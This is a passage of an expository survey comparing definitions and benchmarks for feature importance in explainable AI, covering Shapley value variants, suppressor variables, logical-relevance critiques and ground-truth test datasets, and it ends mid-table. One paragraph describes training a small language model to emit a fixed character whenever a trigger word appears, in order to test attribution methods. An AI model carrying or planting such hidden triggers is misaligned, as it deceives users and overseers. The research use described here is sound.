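*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that an input the model ignores should always score zero. Its example is the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the inputs are fair bits that are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the model predicts 1, which is ½ above its average. In the conditional version of the Shapley value, knowing $X_2$ reveals $X_1$, so each feature gets ¼. In the interventional version, $X_1$ gets the full ½ and $X_2$ gets 0.

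Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by distinguishing the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. A bank clerk can type a different income into a credit model without changing the applicant's debts. They therefore argue that to measure how one input affects the output, we should hold that input fixed and draw the others from their usual joint distribution. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world. It also means that the shortcut in SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee justified as an approximation to the conditional expectation, is the right quantity and the conditional expectation is the wrong one. Janzing and colleagues wanted to discourage attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates, such as the one by Aas and colleagues.

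Shapley's own conditions do not support them in the conditional version, though they seem to. The condition that a feature must get zero if it never adds anything concerns the value function, not the model, and $X_2$ does add something to the value function, because learning that it equals 1 raises the expected prediction from ½ to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore proposed a separate condition, called Dummy, under which a feature scores zero if changing it can never change the model's output.

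In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the application. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. They note that a nonzero score like this can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out, though a simple correlation analysis could also reveal this.

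Two further experiments each support a different version. The first used loan data from the lending site LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by score and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the output by exactly its interventional score, $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$. The choice still matters in practice, because a refused applicant who follows the conditional scores may work hard to change something the model ignores.

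The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. The lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group, and it may keep the wrong ones, so the conditional scores partly correct the model's mistake by sharing credit within the group. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, the interventional scores also spread the credit. The experiment therefore supports changing the regression as much as changing the definition of importance.

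The 2020 paper *Causal Shapley Values* takes a third position, that the answer depends on why the features are correlated. It treats the known features as if someone had set their values in the outside world, not just at the model's input. Suppose a linear model uses the level of a drug in the blood and ignores the dose. Changing the dose changes the blood level, so the dose gets as much credit as in the conditional version. If an unused feature is correlated with a used one only because they share a cause, changing the unused one has no effect and it gets zero credit. A dataset designer therefore can't derive this answer from a correlation matrix alone.

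*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the interventional and conditional versions as a source of controversy, and computes both for prediction tasks based on US census data. It also lists Aas and colleagues under the interventional version and Sundararajan and Najmi under the conditional one, the reverse of how Chen and colleagues classify them.

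### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose one microphone records a voice together with the hum of a fan, and a second microphone next to the fan records only the hum. If $z$ is the voice and $d$ the hum, then

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad y=z.$$

Let a voice $z$ and a hum $d$ be independent, with the same distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. The first recording is $z + d$, and the second is $d$ alone. The second recording helps recover the voice only because subtracting it from the first removes the hum. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

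With only the first recording, the best guess for the voice is half of $x_1$, which explains half of its variance. The second recording explains none of it by itself, but the two together recover the voice exactly.

| | $x_1$ (voice and hum) | $x_2$ (hum) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley | ¾ | ¼ |

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature like $x_2$ should get no importance. Under their criterion, the "statistical association property", a method may give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. In the simulation, diabetes raises the reading by 40, each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4, and breakfast has no effect on whether the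 patient is diabetic. The Shapley values nevertheless associate a large breakfast with a lower probability of diabetes. The calculation is correct, because a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes in someone who has just eaten a lot. But a researcher looking for causes of diabetes in these scores might conclude that a heavy breakfast protects against it.

The opposing argument is that the prediction needs the suppressor. Without the second microphone, the explained variance drops from 1 to ½, so an engineer who removed it because it scored zero would make the system much worse. Under the minimal requirement of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, $x_2$ must also have a positive score, since it is informative about the voice once $x_1$ is known. Two published requirements therefore contradict each other about the same feature. The association property would also require both XOR bits to score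 zero, since neither alone is associated with the outcome, even though together they determine it.

Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Their alternative keeps Shapley's averaging but changes what happens to the features that are already in the set $S$. Instead of observing them, one sets them by hand:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

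If someone writes a glucose reading into the record by hand, the reading no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so the size of the breakfast provides no information about diabetes and scores zero. For the microphones, if we treat $x_2$ as the hum itself, the same reasoning gives $x_2$ a score of zero and leaves $x_1$ at ¾. The scores sum to only ¾, although the two recordings determine the voice completely.

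This definition requires knowledge of the causal structure, and a variation on XOR shows that data alone cannot supply it. Suppose a sender encrypts a secret bit $Y$ with a random key $X_1$ by transmitting a message $X_2$, which is 1 if the secret and the key differ. The resulting table is identical to the XOR dataset in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ produce $Y$. But here the key is a pure suppressor, because it is unrelated to the secret and helps only to decode the message. Martin and Haufe's definition gives each bit ½ if the two produce $Y$, but in the encryption case it gives the key 0 and the message ½. A method that uses only the data must return the same scores in both cases, so by this definition it is wrong in at least one of them.

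Local scores for suppressors are also easy to misread. When nobody speaks and the hum equals 2, the ideal model $x_1-x_2$ predicts 0, its average prediction. The interventional scores are 2 and −2, and the conditional scores are ½ and −½. Both pairs sum to zero, as they should, but a reader might conclude from the interventional pair that the second microphone reduced the estimate of the voice, when it only removed the hum that the first microphone had added.

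### When a logically irrelevant feature scores higher

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), who explain predictions with formal logic, make a separate critique in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction and no smaller part of the set would do so. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

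Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that are 0 or 1. The model predicts 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, it predicts −½ for $x_2=0$ and 1½ for $x_2=1$. We want to explain the prediction for the input (1, 1), and all four inputs are equally likely. The average prediction is ¾. It is 1 given $x_1=1$, 1¼ given $x_2=1$, and 1 given both. The Shapley values are therefore

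$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_1&=\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac34\big)+\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac54\big)=0,\\
\phi_2&=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\big)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14.
\end{aligned}$$

The first feature alone guarantees the prediction, but scores 0. The second gets all the credit, although changing it would not affect the prediction for this input. Choosing between the conditional and interventional versions doesn't help, because both give the same scores when the features are independent, as they are here.

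Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for yes-or-no classifiers with any number of features above two or three, and later work extends them to continuous models. A follow-up paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), examines two decision trees from the literature. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature scored higher in absolute value than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%). In a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe, this happened for about 17% of inputs. Across five further models, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The calculations treated all combinations of feature values as equally likely, so these percentages do not show how often a doctor would meet the problem among real patients.

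The meningitis tree also illustrates what the two sides disagree about. For one patient, the prediction follows from age together with either the patient's residential zone or the absence of vomiting. Petechiae (small spots on the skin) are irrelevant, yet their absence scores −0.143, while zone and vomiting score 0.045 each. The negative score makes sense as an average, because petechiae alone would guarantee the same prediction, so learning that the patient has none makes that prediction less likely until the other facts are known. The score is useful to a doctor who wants to know how each finding shifts the prediction from its average, but not to one who wants to know which findings are enough to guarantee the prediction.

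Huang and Marques-Silva report and reject the objection that the two approaches measure different things. They write that they cannot imagine any meaning for the scores that would keep people from being misled when a decisive feature gets zero. They also quote an influential 2010 paper in which Strumbelj and Kononenko state that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. In their view, "no sound theory can withstand a single counterexample". But such a counterexample refutes only a theory that is claimed to measure relevance in the logical sense. Shapley's theorem contains no such claim, although some writing about SHAP comes close to making it.

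The critique is most persuasive when a local score is zero. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ raises the expected prediction by ¼ if it comes first and lowers it by ¼ if it comes second, so the two changes cancel. The zero can therefore mean "no effect" or "opposite effects in different orders", and a user who sees only the score cannot tell which. Global scores based on explained variance don't have this problem, because learning another feature never lowers the explained variance. For the same model, these scores are 0.1875 for $x_1$ and 0.375 for $x_2$.

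In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) trace the problem to the value function, and do not blame Shapley's formula either. Their replacement sets $v(S)=1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The two features then score 1 and 0, as the critics think they should. But this value function discards a lot of information. A set that makes the prediction 99% certain has the value 0, the same as a set that gives no information about it. For numerical predictions, the analyst must also choose how much the prediction has to move to count as changed.

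Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared the top five features under the new scores with those from the SHAP software. The average overlap, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers. They conclude that the two tools have essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the iris data. The comparison shows that the choice of value function often matters in practice, but it cannot show which ranking is right.

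Other recent responses mostly modify Shapley values instead of abandoning them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects existing SHAP scores for uses that demand rigor but keeps Shapley's formula and redefines the value function. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining database query answers, interprets the critique as the failure of a null axiom and points to other Shapley-derived scores that would satisfy the axiom.

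Some evidence cited against SHAP probably concerns how its scores are estimated rather than how they are defined. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) found that on average 47% of the inputs SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer. Such inputs cannot affect the output, so their exact interventional scores are zero. SHAP's scores for them were probably estimation errors, which a larger sample or a better algorithm could reduce.

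### What the axioms establish

Advocates of Shapley values often cite Shapley's proof that only one rule meets his four conditions. The proof is sound, but Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether the conditions suit feature importance. Shapley wrote them for players who share winnings, where the payments have to add up to the prize. Importance scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Conditional importances sum to 2 for XOR and to 0 for a feature and its clone, and both sums are sensible if the analyst wants to know how much worse the predictions would be after each deletion.

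Critics of Shapley values also ask why the behavior of small feature sets should count, since a model with only two of fifty features would usually predict badly and nobody would use it. A defender could answer that small sets show which features share information, and that credit can't be divided without knowing this. That answer is reasonable for someone who wants to divide credit, but it doesn't explain why anyone should. Critics also complain that nobody knows what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. This is somewhat overstated, since the value is an average gain in explained variance. Still, conditional importance is easier to act on because it describes the effect of one specific deletion.

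Even people who accept the conditions can disagree about whether a score meets them. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which the model adds two independent features, $f=X_1+X_2$, that each take the value 1 or 2. $X_1$ is 2 with probability 0.9, and $X_2$ is 2 with probability 0.1. For the input (2, 2), $X_1$ scores 0.1 and $X_2$ scores 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a violation of symmetry because the model treats the features identically, but Janzing and colleagues find it sensible because the unusual value contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average. As with the null condition, Shapley's symmetry applies to the value function, which is not symmetric here.

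Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own:

- Importance is zero if and only if the best prediction is not a function of the feature.
- Importance does not depend on how the feature is correlated with the others.
- In a linear rule, importance equals the squared coefficient $\beta_j^2$.

Their motivation is clearest when the features are copies of each other. Let $Y=X_2+\dots+X_{10}$ plus noise, where all ten features, including $X_1$, are identical and have variance 1. The explained variance is $9^2=81$, and the Shapley value divides it equally, so $X_1$ gets 8.1 without appearing in the rule. (The paper's formula, $\gamma^2d^2$, would give 100, more than the total.) Verdinelli and Wasserman regard such credit as misleading, but their first axiom does not settle this case either. Since the features never differ, $Y=9X_1$ plus noise describes the data equally well, and whether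 the best prediction is a function of $X_1$ depends on which formula one writes down.

The third axiom also has a drawback, and Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that it is debatable. It makes importance depend on the choice of units, so switching a feature from meters to centimeters divides its score by 10,000. For the two microphones, whose ideal rule is $x_1-x_2$, the axiom gives both features an importance of 1. Researchers have now defended definitions that give the same suppressor scores of 0, ¼, ½ and 1.

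To satisfy the axioms, Verdinelli and Wasserman consider what conditional importance would be if the feature were independent of the others. Estimating this requires predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur, so they call removing correlation a "Faustian bargain" that introduces other biases. They eventually recommend a simpler measure, which divides conditional importance by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For a linear rule this equals $\beta_j^2$, but for an exact clone it is zero divided by zero.

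### Answers derived from the method under test

A method has an advantage in a test whose reference answers are derived from that method's own definition. Pries and colleagues took their reference answers from their own method, and they concede that "it remains subjective what one considers to be the 'correct' FI [feature importance] values". They also tested other methods against a list of properties they had proved for their own.

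These properties do not all favor the method of Pries and colleagues equally. Hardly anyone would defend a score that depends on the order of the columns or treats interchangeable features differently. Other properties amount to choosing a definition of importance. Pries and colleagues require the scores to sum to the total dependency, arguing that features should share no more credit than there is information. When a feature has a clone, perfect methods for marginal and conditional importance both fail this requirement, although each measures its own target correctly.

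The same circularity appears on the other side of the debate. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as "misleading" if it conflicts with logical relevance, so by this definition SHAP scores can be misleading but their corrected scores cannot. The design of Chen and colleagues' loan experiment favored the interventional scores, and Katakam's slope-based reference scores suit methods that multiply inputs by gradients.

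One way to avoid the problem is to use datasets on which the rival definitions agree, such as the probability dataset or an additive rule with independent features. However, these leave out most of the difficult cases, including clones, suppressors and XOR. The other way is to keep the difficult cases and compare each method with its own target quantity. For the microphones, a conditional method should then return 1 and ½, and a Shapley method ¾ and ¼. This works only if a method's developers state the target before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever definition comes closest to their scores.

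## Whether a trained model has learned the rule built into the data

The reference answers derived so far come from the rule that generated the data, so they are data ground truth. Most importance methods instead explain a trained model, which can predict well without having learned that rule. Testing such a method against these answers therefore assumes that the model relies on the same features as the rule.

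*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) describes a dataset where this assumption can easily fail. Its makers divided images of handwritten digits into small patches and colored the patches at the right edge so that the color correlates with the digit. The strokes determine the label, so an answer key based on the rule marks only the strokes as important. If a model learns the colors because they are easier to learn, a method that correctly identifies the colors fails the test, while one that highlights the strokes passes, as in the earlier example of ships recognized by the water around them. The model's accuracy may not reveal the problem, because if the colors matched the digits perfectly, a model that used them would be as accurate as one that used the strokes.

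### A random forest that prefers redundant features

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, compared one method with both kinds of ground truth. They generated a classification dataset with three informative features and seven redundant ones, which they mixed from the informative ones:

$$X_{\text{red}} = (1-\lambda)\,X_{\text{inf}}W + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}$$

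Here $W$ is a table of weights and $\mathcal{E}$ is random noise. At $\lambda=0$ each redundant feature is an exact weighted sum of the informative ones, and at $\lambda=1$ it is pure noise. Conti and colleagues trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 records, because LIME's random sampling makes its scores vary between runs. They compared the top three features from each run with the three informative features and with the top three in the forest's own ranking.

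Their measure, the weight of evidence, is the logarithm of the factor by which the runs change the odds in favor of a reference set. Before any runs, they give a set of three features a probability of ⅛, or odds of 1 to 7. If 25 of the 50 runs return exactly that set, the odds become even, and the weight of evidence is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. The weight is infinite if every run returns the set and minus infinity if none does.

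When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME's results matched the forest much more closely than they matched the informative features. The forest was relying mainly on redundant features, so a tester who knew only which features were informative would have mistaken this reliance for an error in LIME. At $\lambda=0.7$ and above, the two comparisons gave similar results because the redundant features were too noisy to be useful. The forest may have relied on redundant features at lower noise because a decision tree splits on one feature at a time, and a feature that already combines the three informative ones may separate the classes in fewer splits.

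At $\lambda=0$, the answer key may not even be right about the data. Barring coincidences, any three of the ten columns are enough to reconstruct the other seven, so all 120 possible sets of three carry the same information. The three "informative" columns differ from the rest only in that the software generated them first.

Between $\lambda=0.5$ and $0.7$, LIME's explanations agreed better with the data than with the forest, which is odd because LIME has access only to the forest. Conti and colleagues suspect that LIME was sampling too widely around each record, and at $\lambda=0.65$ a narrower radius brought the two levels of agreement closer together. The forest's ranking may also be part of the problem, but Conti and colleagues do not say how they computed it. If it is a standard global ranking, such as impurity importance, the model ground truth in this study is the output of another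 importance method, and it describes the whole dataset while LIME explains one record at a time.

### Answer keys for graph networks

Research on graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and edges such as molecules, ran into this problem early. The first benchmark for explaining them, from 2019, planted a small pattern shaped like a house in a random graph, with labels that depended on the pattern. An explanation method passed if it found the house. Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that this comparison is often unfair. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review, summarizes their objections:

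- The network may have a default answer. If graphs of class 0 contain pattern A and graphs of class 1 contain pattern B, the network can look only for B and otherwise answer 0. It never uses A, so no correct method would find A.
- Part of a pattern may be enough. A network that recognizes the house by its roof doesn't use the walls.
- A trivial method may find the answer. If the planted pattern always consists of a node's nearest neighbors, a method can score well by listing neighbors without examining the network at all.
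- The network may be poorly trained, or its architecture may force it to process other parts of the graph as well.

Later studies confirmed two of these objections. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of nodes, a square or a triangle predicted the label almost as well as the full house. A method that returned only the square might therefore have described the network exactly and still received a lower score for leaving out a node. According to the review, Amara and colleagues showed in 2022 that simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by their connections, almost always beat the specialized methods on the early benchmarks.

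Faber and colleagues responded with three new datasets designed to avoid these faults, and no method did well on all three. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) turned their recommendations into a general data generator. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* instead proposed searching for the smallest pattern that accounts for a specific network's predictions and using that pattern as the answer key. Because the key applies only to that network, the tester has to repeat the search for each new one.

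### Writing the model by hand

The most direct remedy is to skip training. If testers write the model themselves, they know its behavior completely, and any wrong score comes from the method. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a software package on this principle. They compare its parts to the unit tests programmers use to check one function at a time. For most of the tests, they set the weights of a small neural network by hand and pair it with artificial data for one kind of behavior. In the simplest, the network returns a weighted sum of its inputs. In others, one feature cancels another, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical one, or the network computes a logical AND or OR.

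The package's most useful result came from a test with irrelevant features. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so a feature that adds the same amount to all of them cannot affect the prediction, and its correct importance is zero. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, should pass this test, but the version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalization step that DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended for explanations of the raw scores but Captum applied to explanations of the probabilities. When the step was applied as recommended, the error fell to zero.

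On networks that Lee and colleagues trained for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002. Anyone who tested only trained networks would probably have missed the fault, or blamed a larger error on imperfect training.

With a hand-written model, the tester knows what the model does but still has to choose a definition of importance. Lee and colleagues derive most of their reference scores by setting features to zero one after another and recording how the output changes. The order matters when features interact, and they use opposite orders in two of their tests. Suppose a model has two features, $x$ and $c$, and its output is $x$ if $c$ is 0, and 0 if $c$ is 1. For $x=3$ and $c=1$, the output is 0.

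| Rule for the reference scores | $x$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set $c$ to zero first, then $x$ (the cancellation test) | 3 | −3 |
| Set $x$ to zero first, then $c$ (the interaction test) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, the average of both orders | 1.5 | −1.5 |

A cancellation is an interaction in which the second weight is zero, so the package defines the correct answer in two different ways for the same kind of function, and this affects the published errors. Three gradient-based methods, which give both features zero when they cancel, had no error on the interaction test and a mean squared error of 0.175 on the cancellation test. A sampling method for Shapley values had errors of 0.073 on the interaction test and 0.055 on the cancellation test. Exact Shapley values would be wrong by half as much as the gradient methods on each canceled pair, so their squared error would be a quarter as large,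 about 0.044. Most of the 0.055 therefore probably comes from the choice of definition. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values but had an error of 0.470 on the cancellation test, and most of that must be estimation error.

A third test has a similar problem. It covers features whose zero value matters, such as a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues write that a good method should give such a feature a nonzero score, but their formula for the reference score compares the output before and after the feature is set to zero. If the feature is already zero, the output doesn't change, so the reference score is zero.

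Hand-written networks can also be unrepresentative of trained ones. On the cancellation test, the gradient-based methods did better on trained networks than on the hand-written one, even though the trained networks had only approximated the rule. DeepLIFT's error, for example, was 0.061 on the trained networks and 0.175 on the hand-written one. In the hand-written network, a canceled pair switches off its neuron completely, so no gradient passes through it. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. The output of a method that looks inside a network depends on how the network computes a function as well as on which function it computes, so results on a hand-written network may not carry over to a trained one that computes the same function.

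Guidotti had taken a similar approach in 2021 with classifiers made of explicit rules instead of trained models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who include Guidotti, point out that such classifiers can test only methods that need only inputs and outputs. A set of rules has no layers or gradients, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can't be applied to it.

### Making the planted feature indispensable

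To test methods on ordinary trained networks, researchers can alter the data so that a network can become accurate only by using a particular feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with real photographs. It responds to earlier studies in which the planted feature was sufficient for accuracy but not necessary. One 2020 study trained networks to tell dogs from birds in pictures where the background always matched the animal. Because a network could classify the backgrounds alone, the researchers concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so nobody could tell which of the two it used for a complete picture.

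Their own procedure first makes the original content less informative. They take photographs from two classes, keep each label with probability $r$, and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. Next, they change the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labeled positive. If a network's expected accuracy exceeds the limit, it must be using the watermark.

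A network that ignores the watermark can score above the limit by luck, but rarely by much. With $r=0.5$ and 200 test images, it has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60%. At $r=0.8$, an accuracy of 90% shows that the network uses the watermark but not how much it still relies on the original content. At $r=0.5$, the original content is useless, so if the network is nearly perfect, a correct method should give almost all the credit to the watermark.

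Zhou and colleagues also dealt with the default-answer problem. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network can check only the top edge and treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class. They therefore count credit as correct anywhere that any of the changes could affect, even where a particular image has no watermark.

For the main experiment, they collected photographs of bird species that are hard to tell apart, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They assigned labels at random and trained 100 networks, each on photographs altered in one of five ways: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. They counted only the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, about 70% of the total. None of the five explanation methods consistently assigned all the credit to the altered area. SHAP came closest, assigning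 it 69% on average, but the altered area covered an average of 40% of the image, so credit spread at random would have reached 40%.

This is strong evidence of misplaced credit when the change is a watermark, but somewhat weaker evidence when the change is in brightness. Knowing how bright the rest of a photograph is helps in deciding whether one part is too bright, so the rest acts as a suppressor variable, like the second microphone in the earlier example. A network that made this comparison would use pixels outside the changed area, and a method that gave those pixels some credit would be right under most of the definitions above.

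The procedure also doesn't determine which pixels inside the area matter. A network may recognize a watermark by a single letter, so the tester can fairly fault a method for highlighting pixels outside the watermark but not for highlighting only part of it.

Some image datasets serve the same goal by making the background uninformative. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test images use scenes that do not appear in training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the researchers "reasonably assume" that the networks relied on the shapes. That seems right for the shape as a whole, but their reference marks every pixel of the shape as important, although one corner may be enough to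 rule out a circle. XAI-Units includes a similar image dataset, and its reference adds a three-pixel border around each shape because networks often detect edges. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a method's score can depend on which one the tester makes.

A balanced background is weaker evidence that a model relies on the shape when the model is less accurate. In the XAI-Units experiments, the feature importance methods gave the shape 94% to 96% of the credit for convolutional networks, which build up an image from local details. They gave it only 68% to 71% for vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. But the transformers were right on only 82% of the test images, so they may well have been using the background, and the low share does not show that the methods failed.

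XAI-TRIS, which Clark, Wilming and Haufe published in 2023, extends this kind of test to harder rules. Its images contain shapes like Tetris pieces, and the researchers know which pixels distinguish the classes. In the XOR version, every image contains the same two shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. In one class the shapes are both brighter or both darker, and in the other there is one of each. Popular methods were often no better than random scores or a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model. The explanations also differed greatly between types of network trained on the same data. Some of that variation could be correct, since different networks may use different pixels, but scoring them all against a single answer key based on the data counts all of it as error.

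XAI-Units also has a planted feature for language models. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appears in a prompt. They made two versions, and both responded to the word every time. The more aggressively trained version lost most of its other abilities, solving 8% of a set of school math problems, compared with about half for the original model. Feature ablation, which removes one word at a time, gave the trigger word a score of 1.00 in this version but only 0.08 in the other. Integrated Gradients gave it 0.04 and −0.01, respectively. A tester who knows that a word causes the response evidently still doesn't know how much credit the word should get, even for two models that respond to it equally reliably.

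### Comparing two models or two inputs

In 2019, Yang and Kim tried to determine only whether a feature should matter more in one situation than in another, not how important it is. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Yang and Kim pasted objects from one image collection onto scenes from another and gave each picture two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. If one network learns to name the objects and another learns to name the scenes, the object's pixels should be rated more important for the first network than for the second.

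The same idea works with a single network and two inputs. If a dog appears equally often in every kind of scene, it doesn't help a network identify the scene, so pasting a dog into a picture should not make that part of the picture more important.

Comparing the networks exposes a method that ignores the model, such as an edge detector, which produces the same map for both. The comparison also needs no absolute reference score, but without one it can't detect a method that triples every score, or one that gives half the credit to irrelevant pixels in both networks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count the reliance on comparisons as a limitation, and Lee and colleagues list the benchmark as having no ground truth.

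Even the expected direction of the difference can be uncertain. Zhou and colleagues discuss a version of the test in which the object correlates with the type of scene. A network that classifies scenes may never use the object, even though the correlation suggests it should be important, because the background already identifies the scene perfectly. The comparison is safest when the two networks need different information, as when one classifies objects, the other classifies scenes, and the two labels are unrelated.

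### Removing a part and measuring the change

The fourth remedy accepts whatever the network has learned and measures it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 imaginary bird species. The species differ in five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because software draws each picture, it can draw the same bird again without its beak and fill the gap with the real background. The importance of part $S_j$ is the resulting drop in the network's output for the species:

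$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Removing part of a real photograph normally produces a picture unlike any in the training data, so the network's output may be arbitrary. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training data. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one cannot turn it into another valid species.

The reference comes from the network's own behavior, so it remains valid even if the network has learned a shortcut or makes many mistakes. If the network ignores beaks, the correct score for the beak is zero, regardless of the rule for the species. However, the reference gives only one score per part, so it does not show which pixels of the beak matter.

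Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design to three other kinds of data. First, they turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species because some had differed only in color. Then they converted each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the center, so that removing the wings changes one stretch of the series. The third dataset is a table with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

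$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)+0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big)+0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6.$$

A table has no parts that can be cut out, so the test is to lower one feature by a single step and measure the change in the network's output.

The test covered nine methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP, a form of SHAP for time series. RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the effects, and LORE derives its scores from decision rules fitted near the input. The table shows how much each method's distribution of credit overlaps with the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

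| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, window | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, region | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The differences on silhouettes are too small to rank the methods. The top three are within 0.002 of each other, while each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.43 across images. A second measure, which compares the credit on relevant pixels with the credit on random ones, nearly reversed the order and put LIME first. KernelSHAP probably failed on the time series because it treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature, although neighboring points are closely related.

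The plain gradient's near-perfect result on the table is weak evidence of its quality, because the test almost guarantees it. The change in output after a step of 0.01 is very nearly the slope multiplied by 0.01, and the gradient method reports the slope. For a method with a different target, this reference can be badly misleading. For example, the record $x=(1, 1, 0.5)$ has a weighted sum of 0.84. A sine is almost flat at its peak, so lowering $x_1$ or $x_2$ by one step hardly changes the sum, and $x_3$ accounts for 94% of the changes from the three separate steps. If the network's output follows the sum smoothly, the reference gives $x_3$ 94% of the credit. Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the sum to 0.34 and change the label, whereas setting $x_3$ to 0 would lower it only to 0.75 and leave the label unchanged. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran with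 zero as the reference input, measure the effect of these larger changes, so part of their apparent error is a difference in definition.

Removing whole parts, as in the bird pictures, avoids the problem with small steps but not the problem of interactions. Removing one part at a time shows what that part adds when all the others are present, which is a local version of conditional importance. Suppose a network's output depends on two parts that are both present, and removing a part changes that part's input from 1 to 0.

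| Rule | Output with both | Single removal | Shapley value |
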